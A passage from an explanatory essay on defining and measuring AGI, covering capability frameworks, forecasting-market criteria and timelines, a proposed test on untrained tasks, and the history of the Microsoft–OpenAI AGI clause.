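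On-the-spot reasoning is more relevant, because Hendrycks and colleagues define it as solving novel problems that habit alone cannot solve. Within it, they give a single point to adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. Their example is a card-sorting test that tells the player only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation. Storing memories of new experiences, where both models scored zero, is also relevant to learning after training. A system could get full marks in the other eight domains through heavy training on familiar kinds of task, and so score 80 without being able to handle a new kind.

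To score 100 points, a system would have to do well in every domain, which is more than people usually mean by general intelligence. A blind professor would lose most of the points for visual processing, but nobody would doubt her general intelligence. Adding the ten scores with equal weights is also a choice. Taking their geometric mean instead would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it scored zero for storing memories.

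Hendrycks and colleagues describe the abilities and give examples, but they deliberately did not publish a fixed dataset. Anyone can test a model by hand with new questions, which makes contamination less likely, but two testers may give the same model different scores. Their project page lists results for GPT-4 and GPT-5 only, so Astra and the other leading models of late 2026 have no official score on the scale.

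Google DeepMind proposed a similar framework in March 2026, with Shane Legg among its contributors. According to Huxiu, the framework compares AI systems with ordinary people in ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), executive function, problem solving and social cognition. DeepMind judged that leading models exceeded most people in mathematics, factual memory and pattern recognition, but did worse at learning from new experience, keeping track of long conversations and understanding social situations. The company offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests in the five faculties where it thought existing tests were weakest.

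The framework treats learning as a separate faculty, which gives the ability to go beyond training more weight than a single point out of 100. A profile of ten results also shows where a system is weak, which an average can hide. But the framework does not specify which profile counts as AGI, and the company was still looking for tests for half of the faculties.

The AGI Society took a third approach and responded to the claims about Astra by listing tests that researchers had already proposed. These include a coffee test attributed to Steve Wozniak, a test in which a robot attends university, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which requires a system to do human jobs. Another test, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, automatically generates new interactive environments and adjusts to the system's speed and level. Using new environments helps prevent contamination, though a developer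 could generate similar ones for training.

The society also collected Astra's results on current benchmarks but did not combine them into a verdict. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Someone who chose only one of these scores could make the model look nearly finished or less than half finished.

One entry on its list does have a pass mark. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Ten is a small sample. If the tasks were drawn at random from a larger pool, a system that could do 60% of the pool would still pass eight or more about 17% of the time. The tasks were not drawn at random, however. They are also public, so developers can train for them, and a pass would therefore be better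 evidence of breadth than of ability beyond training.

### What the forecasting questions require

A forecast about AGI needs an event that somebody can check, so the people who write forecasting questions have had to choose tests too. On Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast future events, the easier of two well-known questions concerns the first "weakly general" AI system. Metaculus requires a single system that can do all of the following:

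- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, working from images of the pages
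- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

Two of these conditions limit preparation. The training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams, but can include any amount of other mathematics that is arguably distinct from them. The limit on play restricts what Chollet calls experience, so it measures how quickly the system learns.

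Both limits cause problems in practice. The web contains many SAT papers, so a model trained on most of the web may fail the condition even if it could solve far harder problems. If the model is closed, nobody outside the company can count the papers in its training data. The 100-hour limit applies to one famous game from 1984. People have published complete guides to that game, so a model trained on one of them starts with information about where the keys are.

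The harder question is about the first "general" AI system. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies Metaculus's criteria, the system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to expose the machine and participants can send text, images and audio. Metaculus also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions and do well on tests of expert knowledge and programming.

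None of these conditions restricts the training data. The conversation may still test untrained ability, because good judges can invent tasks on the spot, but how new the tasks are depends on the judges. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* includes the objection that a rigid model, unable to create new capabilities for itself, might still satisfy the Metaculus question. Traders give a 76% probability that the question is too weak. This is weak evidence, because the market is tiny and its resolution depends on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system an AGI.

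The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, relies on a panel instead of tests. In a survey from April and May 2026, published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition has no condition about training, so a system that had practised every one of those jobs would count.

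The table gives the estimates from mid-2026.

| Forecast | What would settle it | Any limit on preparation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four named tests | Fewer than ten SAT exams, less than 100 hours of one game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Conversation, assembly, knowledge and programming tests | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Agreement among most panellists | None | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

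The dates are 22 years apart, but the definitions don't explain the whole gap. The institute's 2050 is a conditional date. Its experts gave a median probability of 80% that the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, and 2050 is the median year if this happens. A person who held exactly those views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%. The respondents also differ. The institute's superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, gave a median of 2047.

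The way a site summarizes its forecasts also affects the date it displays. In 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) displayed June 2033 for the harder question, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. The range extends less than five years before the central date but twelve years after it. When forecasts are skewed this way, the average date is later than the median. Manifold's copy of the question, which displays an average, has shown 2036. Part of the difference probably comes from using an average instead of a median, though Manifold's traders may also disagree with Metaculus' forecasters.

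Changes over time are easier to interpret because the wording stays the same. On Metaculus, the estimate for the harder question moved from June 2033 in 2025 to September 2032 in March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, and was October 2032 in late July. The estimate for the easier question moved later, from November 2027 to August 2028, even though models improved greatly during that period. One plausible reason is that forecasters increasingly doubted that anyone would run the four old tests under the required conditions. If so, the estimate reflects when forecasters expect someone to run the tests as well as when they think a machine could pass them.

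### A forecasting question about untrained tasks

Nobody has to use proxies like these. The beyond-training definition could itself become a forecasting question, for example: "Before 1 January 2031, will a single AI system succeed at 279 or more of 300 new kinds of task, under the conditions below?" A system with no more than 21 failures would show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 10% of the kinds of task in the chosen population. The conditions might be:

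- An independent panel publishes the population of tasks and their weights. It draws the 300 kinds only after the developer has fixed the model's parameters and the harness.
- Auditors search the complete training data, including any reinforcement learning tasks, and the panel replaces every kind of task they find there.
- Ten adults who have never done the task attempt it with the same instructions and time limit. The system succeeds if it does at least as well as the median person.
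- In 60 of the 300 tasks, the right decision is to stop, refuse or ask for help. The panel records the right decision and its reasons in advance.
- Nobody helps the system once it has started.

The decision tasks are realistic. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a user changing careers wanted a job-search website. An earlier model worked for more than 13 minutes and delivered one, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the user was moving into. OpenAI chose the example, so it does not show how often the model asks at the right moment.

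People could still dispute the result, partly because the auditors would need a rule for deciding when two tasks are of the same kind, and a strict rule would reject tasks that a loose one accepted. If the panel invented a board game and the training data contained 5,000 others, one auditor might call the game a new kind of task and another might not. The panel can reduce the problem by publishing its rule with worked examples and reporting the score under both a strict rule and a loose one.

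The comparison with people has a similar weakness, because nobody can check everything an adult has done before. Someone who has never repaired a clock may have repaired bicycles for years. Taking the median of ten people reduces the effect of one person's unusual experience, but not the effect of experiences that most adults share.

The question could also resolve "no" for reasons unrelated to the system's ability. A company might refuse to open its training data to auditors or decline to pay for the test. The more widely a developer trains its model, the fewer new kinds of task the panel can draw from, until the test no longer represents ordinary work. Forecasters would have to estimate these obstacles as well as technical progress. The site could help separate the two by also asking whether anyone will run the test.

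### The AGI clause

For several years, a good deal of money depended on this kind of judgement. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI technologies". VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as saying that its nonprofit board would determine when it had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. The definition came from OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and it included no test.

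One party to the deal could therefore end some of the other's rights by declaring that an undefined event had happened. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft was said to be worried about a premature declaration. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts a December 2024 report by The Information that an undisclosed agreement from the previous year counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. That condition is much easier to check than generality. But profits also depend on prices, competition and the cost of chips, so the condition had poor construct validity as a measure of intelligence.

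On 28 October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. Under the new agreement, as Microsoft (2025) set it out, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Several terms depended on the outcome:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive right of its Azure cloud service to offer access to OpenAI's models through an API, lasted until AGI.
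- The companies' revenue-sharing agreement lasted until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer ended with AGI. They ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, with safety guardrails. This made a declaration of AGI less consequential, though it still mattered.

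A panel prevents one side from judging its own case, but it does not supply a definition. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear what definition the panel would use or how the panel would work. A joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) on 27 February said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether anyone had achieved it remained the same, but did not give the definition.

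Two months later, on 27 April, the companies announced another amendment, which does not mention AGI. According to Microsoft (2026), its licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, subject to a total cap but "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman's remark in September that the term no longer served as a contractual trigger supports his reading.

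The companies said the amendment gave them greater predictability. The payments now depend on a date and a sum of money, so neither company has to establish whether a system is an AGI to know what it owes. OpenAI also gained the freedom to sell all its products through any cloud provider, so the companies had other commercial reasons to renegotiate, and the change does not prove that an expert panel could never have reached a verdict.
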